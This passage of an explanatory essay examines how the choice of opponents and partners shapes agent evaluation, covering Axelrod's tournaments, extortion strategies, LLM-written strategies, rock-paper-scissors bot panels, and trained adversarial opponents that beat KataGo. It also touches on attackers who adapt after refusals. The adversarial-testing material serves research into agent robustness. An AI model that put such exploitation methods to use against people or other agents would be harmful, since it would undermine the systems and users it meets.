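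People and algorithms also cooperated by different rules. In the versions where both often cooperated, people mostly used Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger, while the algorithms often used Win-Stay Lose-Shift or a rule the paper calls win-shift-lose-shift. Two copies of Win-Stay Lose-Shift return to mutual cooperation two rounds after one of them defects. Win-shift-lose-shift cooperates only in the round after both players defect, so two algorithms using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The table shows how win-shift-lose-shift would do in the long run with other partners, when mutual cooperation earns 48 points, mutual defection 25, a lone defector 50 and a lone cooperator 12.

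| Partner | Rule's cooperation | Rule's points a round | Partner's points a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 50% | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Always Defect | 50% | 18.5 | 37.5 |
| Always Cooperate | 0% | 50 | 12 |

The rule cooperates equally often with a copy of itself and with a constant defector, but the defector earns twice as much as the rule does. The rule also exploits a constant cooperator indefinitely. Neither behavior is visible when two copies play each other, but testing the rule against the constant defector and the constant cooperator, two of the simplest scripts, would reveal both within a few rounds. Tests against a learning partner can also miss parts of an agent's disposition if the agent and its partner have settled into a routine.

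Kasberger and colleagues didn't need such tests for the algorithms, because they could read each algorithm's rule from its table, including how it would respond to outcomes that no longer occurred. They had to estimate people's rules from their moves.

The algorithms' rules also depended on their training partners. When the algorithms trained in groups of ten with changing pairs, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and Grim Trigger became the main cooperative rule. Cooperation stayed below 10% except in the two most favorable versions. The learning algorithm was the same, but training took longer in these groups, which may explain part of the change.

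## Does winning a tournament of fixed strategies show that a strategy is good?

Partners affect both which rule a learning algorithm learns and how many points a given rule earns. A strategy's average score in a tournament depends on which opponents take part and how common each one is, even though it covers many opponents rather than a single script.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

For his first tournament, Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. He received 14 and added one that chose its moves at random. The tournament was a *round robin*, in which every program plays every other, and each program also played a copy of itself. Each match had 200 rounds, and the program with the most points overall won. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) recalls his "considerable surprise" that the winner was the simplest entry, Tit-for-Tat,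 which Anatol Rapoport had submitted.

Axelrod circulated the results and invited entries for a second round. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that the 62 entrants could learn from the first round when they designed their programs. This time they didn't know how long the matches would be. Rapoport resubmitted Tit-for-Tat, and it won again. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, and being easy for other players to understand.

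Tit-for-Tat's win in the second tournament was less secure than a single ranking suggests. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Some programs make random choices, so the results varied. Tit-for-Tat won 63% of the time, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays like Tit-for-Tat, but can break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile.

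### The two programs that decided the first tournament

None of the top eight programs in the first tournament defected first, except for some that did so near the end. They therefore scored almost the same against each other, between 594 and 602 points a match. Most of the differences in their totals came from matches with the other seven programs, especially Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score of every match. Each match was separate, so one can use these scores to calculate the ranking without the kingmakers.

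| Programs in the tournament | Winner, average points a match | Tit-for-Tat, average points a match | Tit-for-Tat's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | Tit-for-Tat, 504 | 504 | 1st |
| Without Graaskamp | Tideman and Chieruzzi, 514 | 498 | 2nd |
| Without Downing | Nydegger, 509 | 498 | 2nd |
| Without both | Nydegger, 515 | 490 | 8th |

Tit-for-Tat scored 597 against each kingmaker, and none of the other seven programs in the top eight did well against both. If either kingmaker had not been entered, Tit-for-Tat would have lost the tournament, even though it would have made the same moves in all its other matches.

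The rules mattered too. Tit-for-Tat can't outscore its opponent in any match, so it would have come last if Axelrod had counted wins. Rapoport and colleagues also calculated the results of splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-Tat won in 11% of the 756,756 possible splits, the program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won in 30%, and one by Stein and Rapoport won in 25%. First place therefore depends heavily on the format, but the other two programs weren't necessarily much better than Tit-for-Tat. Each beat it by only 600 points to 595, and similarly small margins decided many of the finals.

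In the second tournament, Tit-for-Tat's lead was harder to upset. Knight, Campbell and colleagues took 209 more recent strategies from a public software library and added them to the original field one at a time. Tit-for-Tat won 85% of these tournaments. When they added four at a time, trying every possible set, it won 75%. The original field suited it, because many entrants had designed their programs to work well with strategies like Tit-for-Tat, and players cooperated in 75% of rounds. With all 209 strategies added at once, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th.

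### When successful strategies become more common

The mix of strategies in a round robin stays the same throughout. In an *evolutionary tournament*, successful strategies become more common, so each strategy's success changes which opponents the others meet.

The difference shows up even with three strategies and ten-round matches. The table gives the points each row's strategy earns against each column's.

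| | Always Cooperate | Tit-for-Tat | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always Defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

A strategy's average score is the mean of the scores in its row, weighted by how common each opponent is. If 60% of players always cooperate, 20% play Tit-for-Tat and 20% always defect, Always Defect earns 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 34.8.

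| Share of Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Always Defect | Always Cooperate | Tit-for-Tat | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 24 | 25.8 | **34.8** |
| 10%, 50%, 40% | 18 | **21.6** | 16 |

Always Defect wins in the first population and comes last in the second, although no strategy has changed.

If the first population evolves, each strategy's share grows or shrinks every generation in proportion to its score divided by the population's average score. Always Defect spreads at first, reaching 78% after nine generations. By then only 3% of the players always cooperate, so Always Defect players have few left to exploit. Tit-for-Tat players still do well with each other, and after 19 generations they make up 94% of the population.

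*Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) lists an "ecological" tournament of this kind, which Axelrod ran with the entries from his second round. Tit-for-Tat won that too. Paul Harrington's entry had come eighth in the round robin, partly by exploiting weak programs. In the ecological tournament, it spread for about 200 generations and then died out after the programs it exploited had gone.

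The result of an evolutionary tournament still depends on the starting field. If the population in the example starts with 79% Always Cooperate, 1% Tit-for-Tat and 20% Always Defect, the defectors take over completely. Tit-for-Tat players are too rare to meet each other often, and they can't recover once the constant cooperators have gone. A strategy that nobody entered at the start also can't appear later.

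### Strategies trained to win

If the ranking depends so much on the field, one can also design a strategy for a particular field. Harper, Knight and colleagues did this with the same software library in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They took several kinds of adjustable program, including lookup tables, small neural networks and finite-state machines, repeatedly varied the settings, and kept those that scored best against more than 170 opponents. They then ran a round robin of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, 50,000 times. The trained strategies took the top 11 places, and Tit-for-Tat never won.

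The most successful strategy was a lookup table with 64 entries. It chose each move based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and its own last two. Remembering how a match began can help a player recognize its opponent, since programs open differently. Recognizing the opponent helps most when the player has trained against the same programs, so a high score could reflect knowledge of these particular opponents as well as good play in general.

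*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) tested 195 strategies from the library in 45,686 tournaments with randomly chosen entrants and settings. In ordinary tournaments with a fixed number of rounds, ten of the 15 best strategies were ones that Harper and colleagues had trained. None of those strategies made the top 15 in tournaments where matches ended at random or moves sometimes went wrong.

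These other settings were often extreme. The chance of a match ending after each round could be anything from 0 to 100%, so in about half of the random-ending tournaments the average match lasted at most two rounds, and short matches favor defection. When the chance was below 10%, trained strategies were among the leaders again. They also took five of the top six places in Harper and colleagues' own tournament with 5% of moves flipped. The trained strategies therefore still did well under moderate changes to the rules. But Glynatsi and Knight chose all their entrants from the library that had supplied the training opponents, so their tournaments couldn't test how the trained strategies would do against strategies from outside it.

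The reconstructed Axelrod tournament comes closer to such a test, because most of its 63 programs were not in the library. Knight, Campbell and colleagues added each of the 209 library strategies to it separately, and the added strategy never won. The winner was always Tit-for-Tat, Borufsen's program or one other original entry. The added strategies included the trained ones, which had beaten Tit-for-Tat in every one of 50,000 tournaments but lost to an entry from 1980 when most of their opponents were unfamiliar. They may still have finished close behind. In the combined tournament of 272 strategies, where most of their opponents were familiar, they took 11 of the top 13 places.

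Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, conclude that no single strategy yet performs well across diverse settings.

### Extortion wins matches and loses ground

Extortionate zero-determinant strategies show most clearly that winning matches is different from earning a high total score. Over a long match, an extortioner never earns less than its opponent. But in Harper and colleagues' tournament, no extortioner was among the 15 highest scorers, even though one called ZD-Extort-4 typically outscored 151 of its 175 opponents. The top scorers each outscored fewer than 61.

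The strongly extortionate script that Hilbe and colleagues tested on people shows why. In the long run, its gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times its opponent's. The table gives long-run points per round, using Axelrod's scoring.

| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns | Opponent earns with its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
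| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two extortioners can each gain three times as much as the other only if both gain nothing, so in a large population of extortioners everyone earns about 1 point a round. A single newcomer playing Win-Stay Lose-Shift loses every match but earns 1.45, so its strategy spreads. Once Win-Stay Lose-Shift has taken over, a lone extortioner would win every match but earn only 2.36, while everyone else would earn about 3. Extortion does better against constant cooperators. In a large population of only extortioners and constant cooperators, the share of extortioners settles at about 44%.

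Adami and Hintze (2013) showed more generally that zero-determinant strategies of this kind are unstable in an evolving population and give way to less coercive ones. Extortioners could survive if they recognized each other and cooperated among themselves, but other strategies would then evolve to imitate the signal they use to recognize each other.

Population size matters because a player doesn't play itself. Suppose one newcomer joins a group of *n* extortioners and earns *g* points a round more than mutual defection would give. Each extortioner gains 3*g* from its match with the newcomer and nothing from the others, which averages 3*g*/*n* over its *n* opponents. The newcomer is therefore ahead only if there are more than three extortioners. This fits a result by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, also from 2013, that extortioners compete successfully in very small populations but not in larger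 ones.

They found that extortion can be a step towards cooperation in larger populations. A constant cooperator earns nothing among constant defectors but 1.91 points among extortioners, while defectors and extortioners each earn 1 point among their own kind. Extortioners can spread by chance among defectors, since both earn the same there, and cooperators can then begin to spread among the extortioners.

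Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also studied two separate populations that play only against each other. Extortion did particularly well there, and it benefited the population that evolved more slowly. A scripted extortioner facing a person or program that learns is an extreme case of this, since the script never changes.

### Refusing to give in

Constant cooperation earns the most against a fixed extortioner, but another strategy may earn more if the extortioner also learns. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it extorts. The generous zero-determinant strategies from the experiments with people are an example.

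Let *x* be the extortioner's average score, *y* the other player's, and χ (chi) the extortion factor, which is 3 in the table above. The extortioner enforces the first of these relations and the strongly generous script enforces the second:

*x* − 1 = χ(*y* − 1)

3 − *x* = ⅓(3 − *y*)

If they play each other, both relations must hold, which gives *y* = 1 + 4/(3χ − 1) and *x* = 1 + 4χ/(3χ − 1). The table compares the results with those against Always Cooperate.

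| Extortion factor | Against Always Cooperate: extortioner, other player | Against the generous script: extortioner, other player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.60, 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.50, 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.38, 1.14 |

An extortioner that adjusts its demands to maximize its own score will keep raising them against a script that always cooperates, but will lower them against the generous script until both players earn 3 points.

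A tournament in which the factor stays at 3 would rank the two players the wrong way round for this purpose. The constant cooperator would earn 1.91 points a round from the extortioner, and the generous script only 1.50. Refusing to give in is a mistake if the extortioner really is a script. It helps only if the extortioner responds to earning less by asking for less, and does so soon enough to make up for the earlier losses.

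### Strategies written by language models

A language model can write out a complete strategy before it meets an opponent. Researchers can then run the strategy against any opponent, including ones the model has never faced.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies in ordinary prose. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o turned them all into code. The researchers ran a *Moran process*, an evolutionary tournament for small populations. In each step, every player plays every other. One player is then chosen at random, with better odds for higher scorers, and a copy of it replaces another randomly chosen player. This continues until all the players have the same attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral). A player draws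 a new strategy from its attitude's set of 25 for every match, so the tournament compares whole sets of strategies.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models, and *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) did so with four Chinese models. Both studies used populations of 12 and ran each condition 500 times. The table shows how often the aggressive strategies took over. If attitude made no difference to scores, they would take over in 33% of runs that start with four players of each attitude and 67% of runs that start with eight aggressive players. In the noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

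| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct prompt | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct prompt | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct prompt | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, game disguised as a real situation | 24% | 65% | 77% |
| GLM-5.1, game disguised as a real situation | 21% | 70% | 80% |

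Aggressive strategies usually did worse than chance when moves went as intended, but noise removed most of that disadvantage or reversed it. Changing Gemini's prompt affected the results more than switching from Gemini to Claude with the direct prompt.

The studies interpret the results without noise as a "cooperative bias" in the models. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in the first extension, the cooperative attitude took over most often. But the neutral strategies usually cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones, so which of the two took over was often close to random. *Not a Monolith* tested this by having a different model recode about a tenth of the strategies. The leading attitude changed in five of 12 cases, each time between cooperative and neutral, but the rate of aggressive takeovers changed by at most four percentage points.

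Even a low rate of aggressive takeovers may not mean that a model prefers cooperation. The prompts told the models which attitude to adopt, so the tournaments measured how well the models wrote each kind of strategy. With the direct prompt, the aggressive strategies written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max almost never cooperated. Its other strategies soon stopped cooperating with them, so the aggressive ones earned only about 1 point a round and took over in 1% of runs. GLM-5.1's aggressive strategies cooperated about 30% of the time and took over in 8%. *Not a Monolith* describes Qwen as resistant to aggressive takeover, but this may simply be because Qwen wrote cruder aggressive strategies.

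*Not a Monolith* used one model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to write all the code, so that differences in coding skill couldn't be mistaken for differences in strategy. Its account of earlier work is partly wrong, because Willis and colleagues had also used a single model to write the code. The first extension had not, so coding skill may explain some of the differences it found between companies. In all three studies, each evolving population contained strategies by only one model, so it is still unknown how Claude's strategies would do in a population with Gemini's.

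### Does a model play the strategy it writes?

If a company runs the finished code as its agent, the written strategy is the agent's disposition, and a tester can examine it directly. But when the model itself chooses each move, the strategy only describes what the model might do.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, worked out each model's strategy from single decisions. They asked each model what it would do in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. GPT-4o's answers matched Grim Trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated unless it had just cooperated while the other player defected, a rule called Forgiver.

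With these answers, the researchers could calculate how each model's rule would score against any opponent. Claude's rule won 12 of 15 round robins among the five models, one for each version of the prompt. The models almost always opened with cooperation and kept it up. Against a constant defector, Forgiver cooperates every other round and earns only half a point a round, compared with about 1 for Grim Trigger. The defector earns slightly more than the 3 points a round that two Forgivers earn with each other, so it could spread in a population of them.

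Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for at least ten rounds. The models always cooperated, as their answers had suggested. This is a weak check on those answers, because the five rules differ mainly after a defection.

The study's other results suggest that a model's rule depends on how researchers ask for it. When Claude saw only the last round, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When it saw the last two, it defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost always.

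Willis and colleagues had models write whole strategies partly because earlier research found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent that copied them. A model can write code that detects such a pattern but still miss it when playing. A tester could check a particular model for this by running both the model and its written strategy against a script with a few planned defections, then feeding the model's own game history to the code and comparing the code's next moves with the model's.

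## Can a panel of unfamiliar partners reveal an agent's weaknesses?

A program that learns a game by playing often does well with the partners it trained with and badly with others. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn in a shared environment, used to judge a program mostly by matches against the strongest player available. Many now also test it with a panel of partners it has never played with. These partners are usually fixed programs, and so still scripted. A panel takes the agent through more sequences of play than one script would, but it can reveal only weaknesses that at least one member happens to exploit.

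### The smallest panel

Suppose a panel for rock-paper-scissors has two members, one that always plays rock and one that always plays scissors. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An agent that always plays rock ties with the first and beats the second, so it averages +0.5 points a round and never loses. An opponent that always played paper would beat it every round, but the panel doesn't include one.

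The agent's *average return* is its mean score against a panel member picked at random. Its *exploitability* is how much it loses, relative to safe play, against the opponent that is worst for it. Safe play earns 0 in this game, so exploitability is the most that any possible opponent could win from the agent. Finding that opponent is rarely feasible, so testers often use *within-panel exploitability*, the most that any panel member wins from the agent. This can't exceed the agent's exploitability, because every panel member is a possible opponent.

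The table gives these measures in points a round for four agents, leaving out the first round.

| Agent | Average return | Within-panel exploitability | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays rock | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always plays paper | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plays whatever beats the opponent's last move | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Plays at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a program that always plays paper to the panel would expose the agent that always plays rock, but not the agent in the third row, which would beat the new program too. The third-row agent loses every round to a program that repeats rock, scissors, paper in that order. After the program plays rock, for example, the agent plays paper and the program plays scissors. This program is no more sophisticated than the others, so a simple script may be enough to find a weakness if the tester chooses the right one.

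### Forty-three programs for rock-paper-scissors

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger panel of 43 programs, or bots, from two competitions in the early 2000s. Competitors entered 25 of the bots, and the organizer added 18 simpler ones, some of them deliberately weak. Each game has 1,000 rounds, so scores range from −1,000 to 1,000.

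Lanctot and colleagues argue that a good agent should have a high average return and be hard to exploit. Some bots rank very differently on the two measures.

| Bot | Average return (rank) | Within-panel exploitability (rank, least exploitable first) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 (1st) | 4 (2nd) |
| Iocainebot | 255 (2nd) | 5 (3rd) |
| Phasenbott | 232 (3rd) | 112 (17th) |
| Russrocker4 | 172 (8th) | 530 (35th) |
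| Shofar | 152 (11th) | 17 (4th) |
| Random bot | 0 (27th) | 1 (1st) |

Russrocker4 has a better average than Shofar, yet one member of the panel beats it by 530 points a game. The random bot is the safest and wins nothing from anyone. (Its exploitability is 1 and not 0 only because the highest of many noisy averages tends to be slightly above zero.)

To estimate how much the panel missed, the researchers trained new opponents against each bot separately. They used two learning methods with four lengths of memory each, and kept the best of the eight results. These opponents won an average of 420 points a game, compared with 316 for the panel member that scored highest against each bot. By this measure, the panel found about 75% of the weakness that the trained opponents found. The true share could be lower, since a better learner might have won more.

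The panel revealed almost nothing about some bots' weaknesses. One bot takes its moves from the digits of pi, so a player who knew this could win all 1,000 rounds, but no panel member beat it by more than 81 points. The panel also missed the weakness of a language model that Lanctot and colleagues tested, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which is now very old. It predicted the opponent's next move and always played the move that would beat the predicted one. It averaged 201 points, and no bot beat it by more than 46. But the method involved no randomness, so an opponent with a copy of the model and its prompt could have worked out each move in advance and won almost every round.

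Chinchilla's average also depended heavily on the weakest bots. It beat six of them by more than 840 points each, and these six games account for two thirds of its average of 201. Without those six bots, it would have averaged about 79 points. It lost to 15 of the 43, mostly by small margins. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model averaged almost the same, 199 points, but the bot that did best against it won by 165. The larger model's advantage was almost entirely that it was harder to exploit.

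An agent's score also depends on whether it has trained against the panel. A program that trained against all 43 bots averaged about 220 points against them. When the researchers trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, over 50 different splits, it averaged only 120 to 130. The held-out bots came from the same competitions as the others, so partners from elsewhere could have lowered the score further. The researchers' best learning agent averaged 258 points with a within-panel exploitability of only 11, but it had trained against every bot on the panel.

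### Partners held back for the test

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) required agents to be tested with unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot was a set of more than 80 test scenarios, each combining a game world with a "background population" of partners. Developers could train their agents in the world as much as they liked, but never with those partners. The researchers produced the partners by reinforcement learning, so they did not have to write each one by hand.

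Melting Pot illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or soon outnumber all others. It therefore tested agents as *visitors*, outnumbered by the background population, and as *residents*, who outnumbered it. In a third mode, every player was a copy of the same agent.

An agent can do well in one of these modes and badly in another. In one of the worlds, players earn points by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. An agent that never cleans can do well as a visitor among players who clean, but a group of its copies would soon run out of berries. Melting Pot's main score covers only the agents under test, so it would not show how much such a visitor harmed the others. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background population's reward as well.

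Tests with unfamiliar partners revealed weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not shown. Agents trained to maximize the group's reward often coped worse with these partners than agents trained to maximize their own reward, perhaps because the group-reward agents had come to rely on partners who also sought the group's reward.

The Concordia contest, held in late 2024, applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the surrounding code that controlled its prompts and memory. The agents had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, join a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, and play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma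 on a reality show. Teams could first test and improve their agents on public scenarios. The organizers then ran the final versions in 14 new scenarios with different places, times and partners.

The agents averaged 0.43 in the new scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the highest possible score in a scenario. Only five did clearly better than the organizers' simple baseline agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior were the hardest, and each of these demands lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

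Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in the first phase. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been fitted too closely to the public scenarios. But the partners and the situations changed together, so the contest can't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar partners. Some participants complained that the organizers had changed the evaluation model partway through. Because Gemma 2 9B sometimes lost track of its task or produced irrelevant text, the low scores are weak evidence of how today's far stronger models would do.

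The ranking changed when the partners changed again. After the 14 scenarios, the five leading entries and the baseline played each other. The entry that had been first came last of the six by Elo rating, the system used in chess, and fourth by three other ranking methods. The new winner had been fourth by Elo. Some of this is probably luck, because only 26 Elo points had separated the first five. A chess player rated 26 points above an opponent would be expected to score about 54%.

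Distinguishing agents reliably can take many games. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) used ten open language models as each other's panel in five one-round games. They found that further games revealed few additional differences after about 150 repetitions of each pairing in each game, or 33,750 games across all 45 pairs of different models. A model's rank also depended on the game. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the ten when setting production levels as one of two competing firms, but second lowest in Chicken, where each player must choose whether to yield.

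### Training an opponent to beat one agent

A tester can train an opponent solely to beat one agent, instead of choosing partners in advance. The agent stays frozen while the opponent plays it repeatedly and learns from the results. This method searches for opponents that nobody thought to include in a panel.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players, and still won 72% when KataGo searched far more deeply, for over an hour per move.

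The trained opponent lost to amateurs, and KataGo could beat any amateur. Yet the opponent beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones that could be captured, a danger KataGo usually detected too late. A panel of the world's best players would probably have missed this weakness, and a tester choosing panel members by skill would have rejected the opponent that revealed it.

Once the weakness was known, KataGo's developer and others tried to repair it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs by playing the repaired programs first against earlier opponents and then against newly trained ones.

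| Repair | Win rate of earlier opponents | Win rate of a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on positions like those the first opponent created | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of training new opponents and then defending against them | A few percent | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

(The programs searched to different depths in these tests, so the rows are not directly comparable.)

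Judging by the middle column, the repairs worked, and they did make attacks harder. One new opponent beat the program from the second row in 81% of games when the program searched lightly, but in only 4% when it searched eight times as much. The new opponents mostly used variations on the same trick, though, which a person who understood the original could have countered easily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed opponent takes little effort compared with finding a new attack, so a good result against a known attacker is weak evidence of safety against the next one.

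In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed a network that is better at recognizing patterns across the whole board. Using 24 games by the original opponent, they found that its attack would succeed 24% of the time against their network, compared with 70% against a conventional one. Their network seems to handle these positions better, but they did not train a new opponent against it.

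A trained opponent also gives only a lower limit on exploitability, because its training may miss weaknesses that exist. In the nine rounds of attack and defense, three of the opponents did poorly against the version of the program they had trained to beat. Their poor results didn't show that those versions were safe, because the last opponent in the series beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the three earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

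### Partners on the same side

An agent can also fail with partners who share its goal. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup on a plate, and both receive the same reward. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves, or with a group of similar agents, did extremely well with those partners.

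The researchers then paired them with a program trained to imitate recorded human play. Their scores fell so sharply that they struggled to match a second program that imitated people. Agents that had trained with a model of human play did much better. Games with real people followed the same pattern, but with smaller differences. Tests with the imitation program, a fixed partner, had therefore correctly predicted which kind of agent would work better with people but overstated the difference.

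Carroll and colleagues explain why training an agent with copies of itself can work in competitive games and fail in cooperative ones. In their competitive example, the agent makes the choice that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent makes the choice that earns both players 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but leaves them with 1 if the partner makes a mistake. An agent that has met only perfect partners has no experience of recovering from such mistakes.

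Partners can reveal an agent's weaknesses by departing only slightly from what it is used to. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), some trained agents stop making progress when a person leaves plates on several counters, even in the simplest kitchen. They stand in a corner or keep picking up an onion and putting it down, although they can perform every remaining step.

Training with a varied panel helps only if the partners differ in the ways that the agent's later partners will. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish. Partners trained to earn the highest reward may move around the kitchen differently, but they all make onion soup. When an agent trained with them meets a person who prefers to cook tomatoes, it spoils their soup. A tester who used a similar panel would miss this failure.

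Both an agent's partner and its environment can be unfamiliar. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones, even when they had trained with many partners. Agents trained with varied partners in varied kitchens did better than the others, both in the new kitchens and in games with 73 people.

### How often will an agent meet its worst opponent?

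One can object that a trained opponent is unlike anyone the agent will meet in practice. After KataGo's release in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyze games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness in the three years before they published their results. For someone who wants a practice partner, KataGo's record against ordinary players is a much better guide than its 97% loss rate against a program built to beat it.

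How rare the worst opponent has to be depends on the agents being compared. Suppose that a share *q* of an agent's opponents are the panel member that is worst for it, and the rest are a random selection from the panel. Its expected score is

(1 − *q*) × average return − *q* × within-panel exploitability.

By this formula, Russrocker4 scores higher than Shofar only if *q* is below about 4%. Phasenbott, which has a higher average than Russrocker4 and does less badly against its worst opponent, scores higher than Shofar until *q* reaches about 46%. A tester could therefore choose confidently between Phasenbott and Shofar with a rough estimate of *q*, but would need a precise one to choose between Russrocker4 and Shofar.

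The average return in this formula is useful only if the panel resembles the agent's future partners. The 43 bots are old competition programs that were convenient to use, and they weren't chosen to represent the opponents an agent would meet today. *q* may also change, because an opponent that discovers a weakness has reason to come back, and others can copy its method. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the trained opponent's method by studying its games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Other people have since used the method to beat several more of the strongest Go programs.

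## Do fixed prompts predict what live users and attackers will bring out?

Many tests of chatbots and AI agents use a fixed list of prompts, which doesn't change in response to what the agent does. Others use a simulated user, a second language model with instructions about what to ask for. It responds to the agent, but only within the limits of its instructions and its own tendencies. A real customer may get confused, lose patience or ask for something else, and a persistent attacker changes approach after each refusal.

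### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares people with simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

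The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite wording, compared with 15%. Simulators also complained less when something went wrong and tended to give details such as an order number at once, while people often waited for the agent to ask.

A simulator can also make an agent look worse. Four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human all produced success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism. When they prompted a simulator to act more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human-like, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

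*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller average gap, but larger gaps on some groups of tasks. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks based on how often an agent built on GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, taking three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The agent's average with the simulator was therefore 50%, and its average with participants from the United States was 45.2%. But it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on the 60% tasks.

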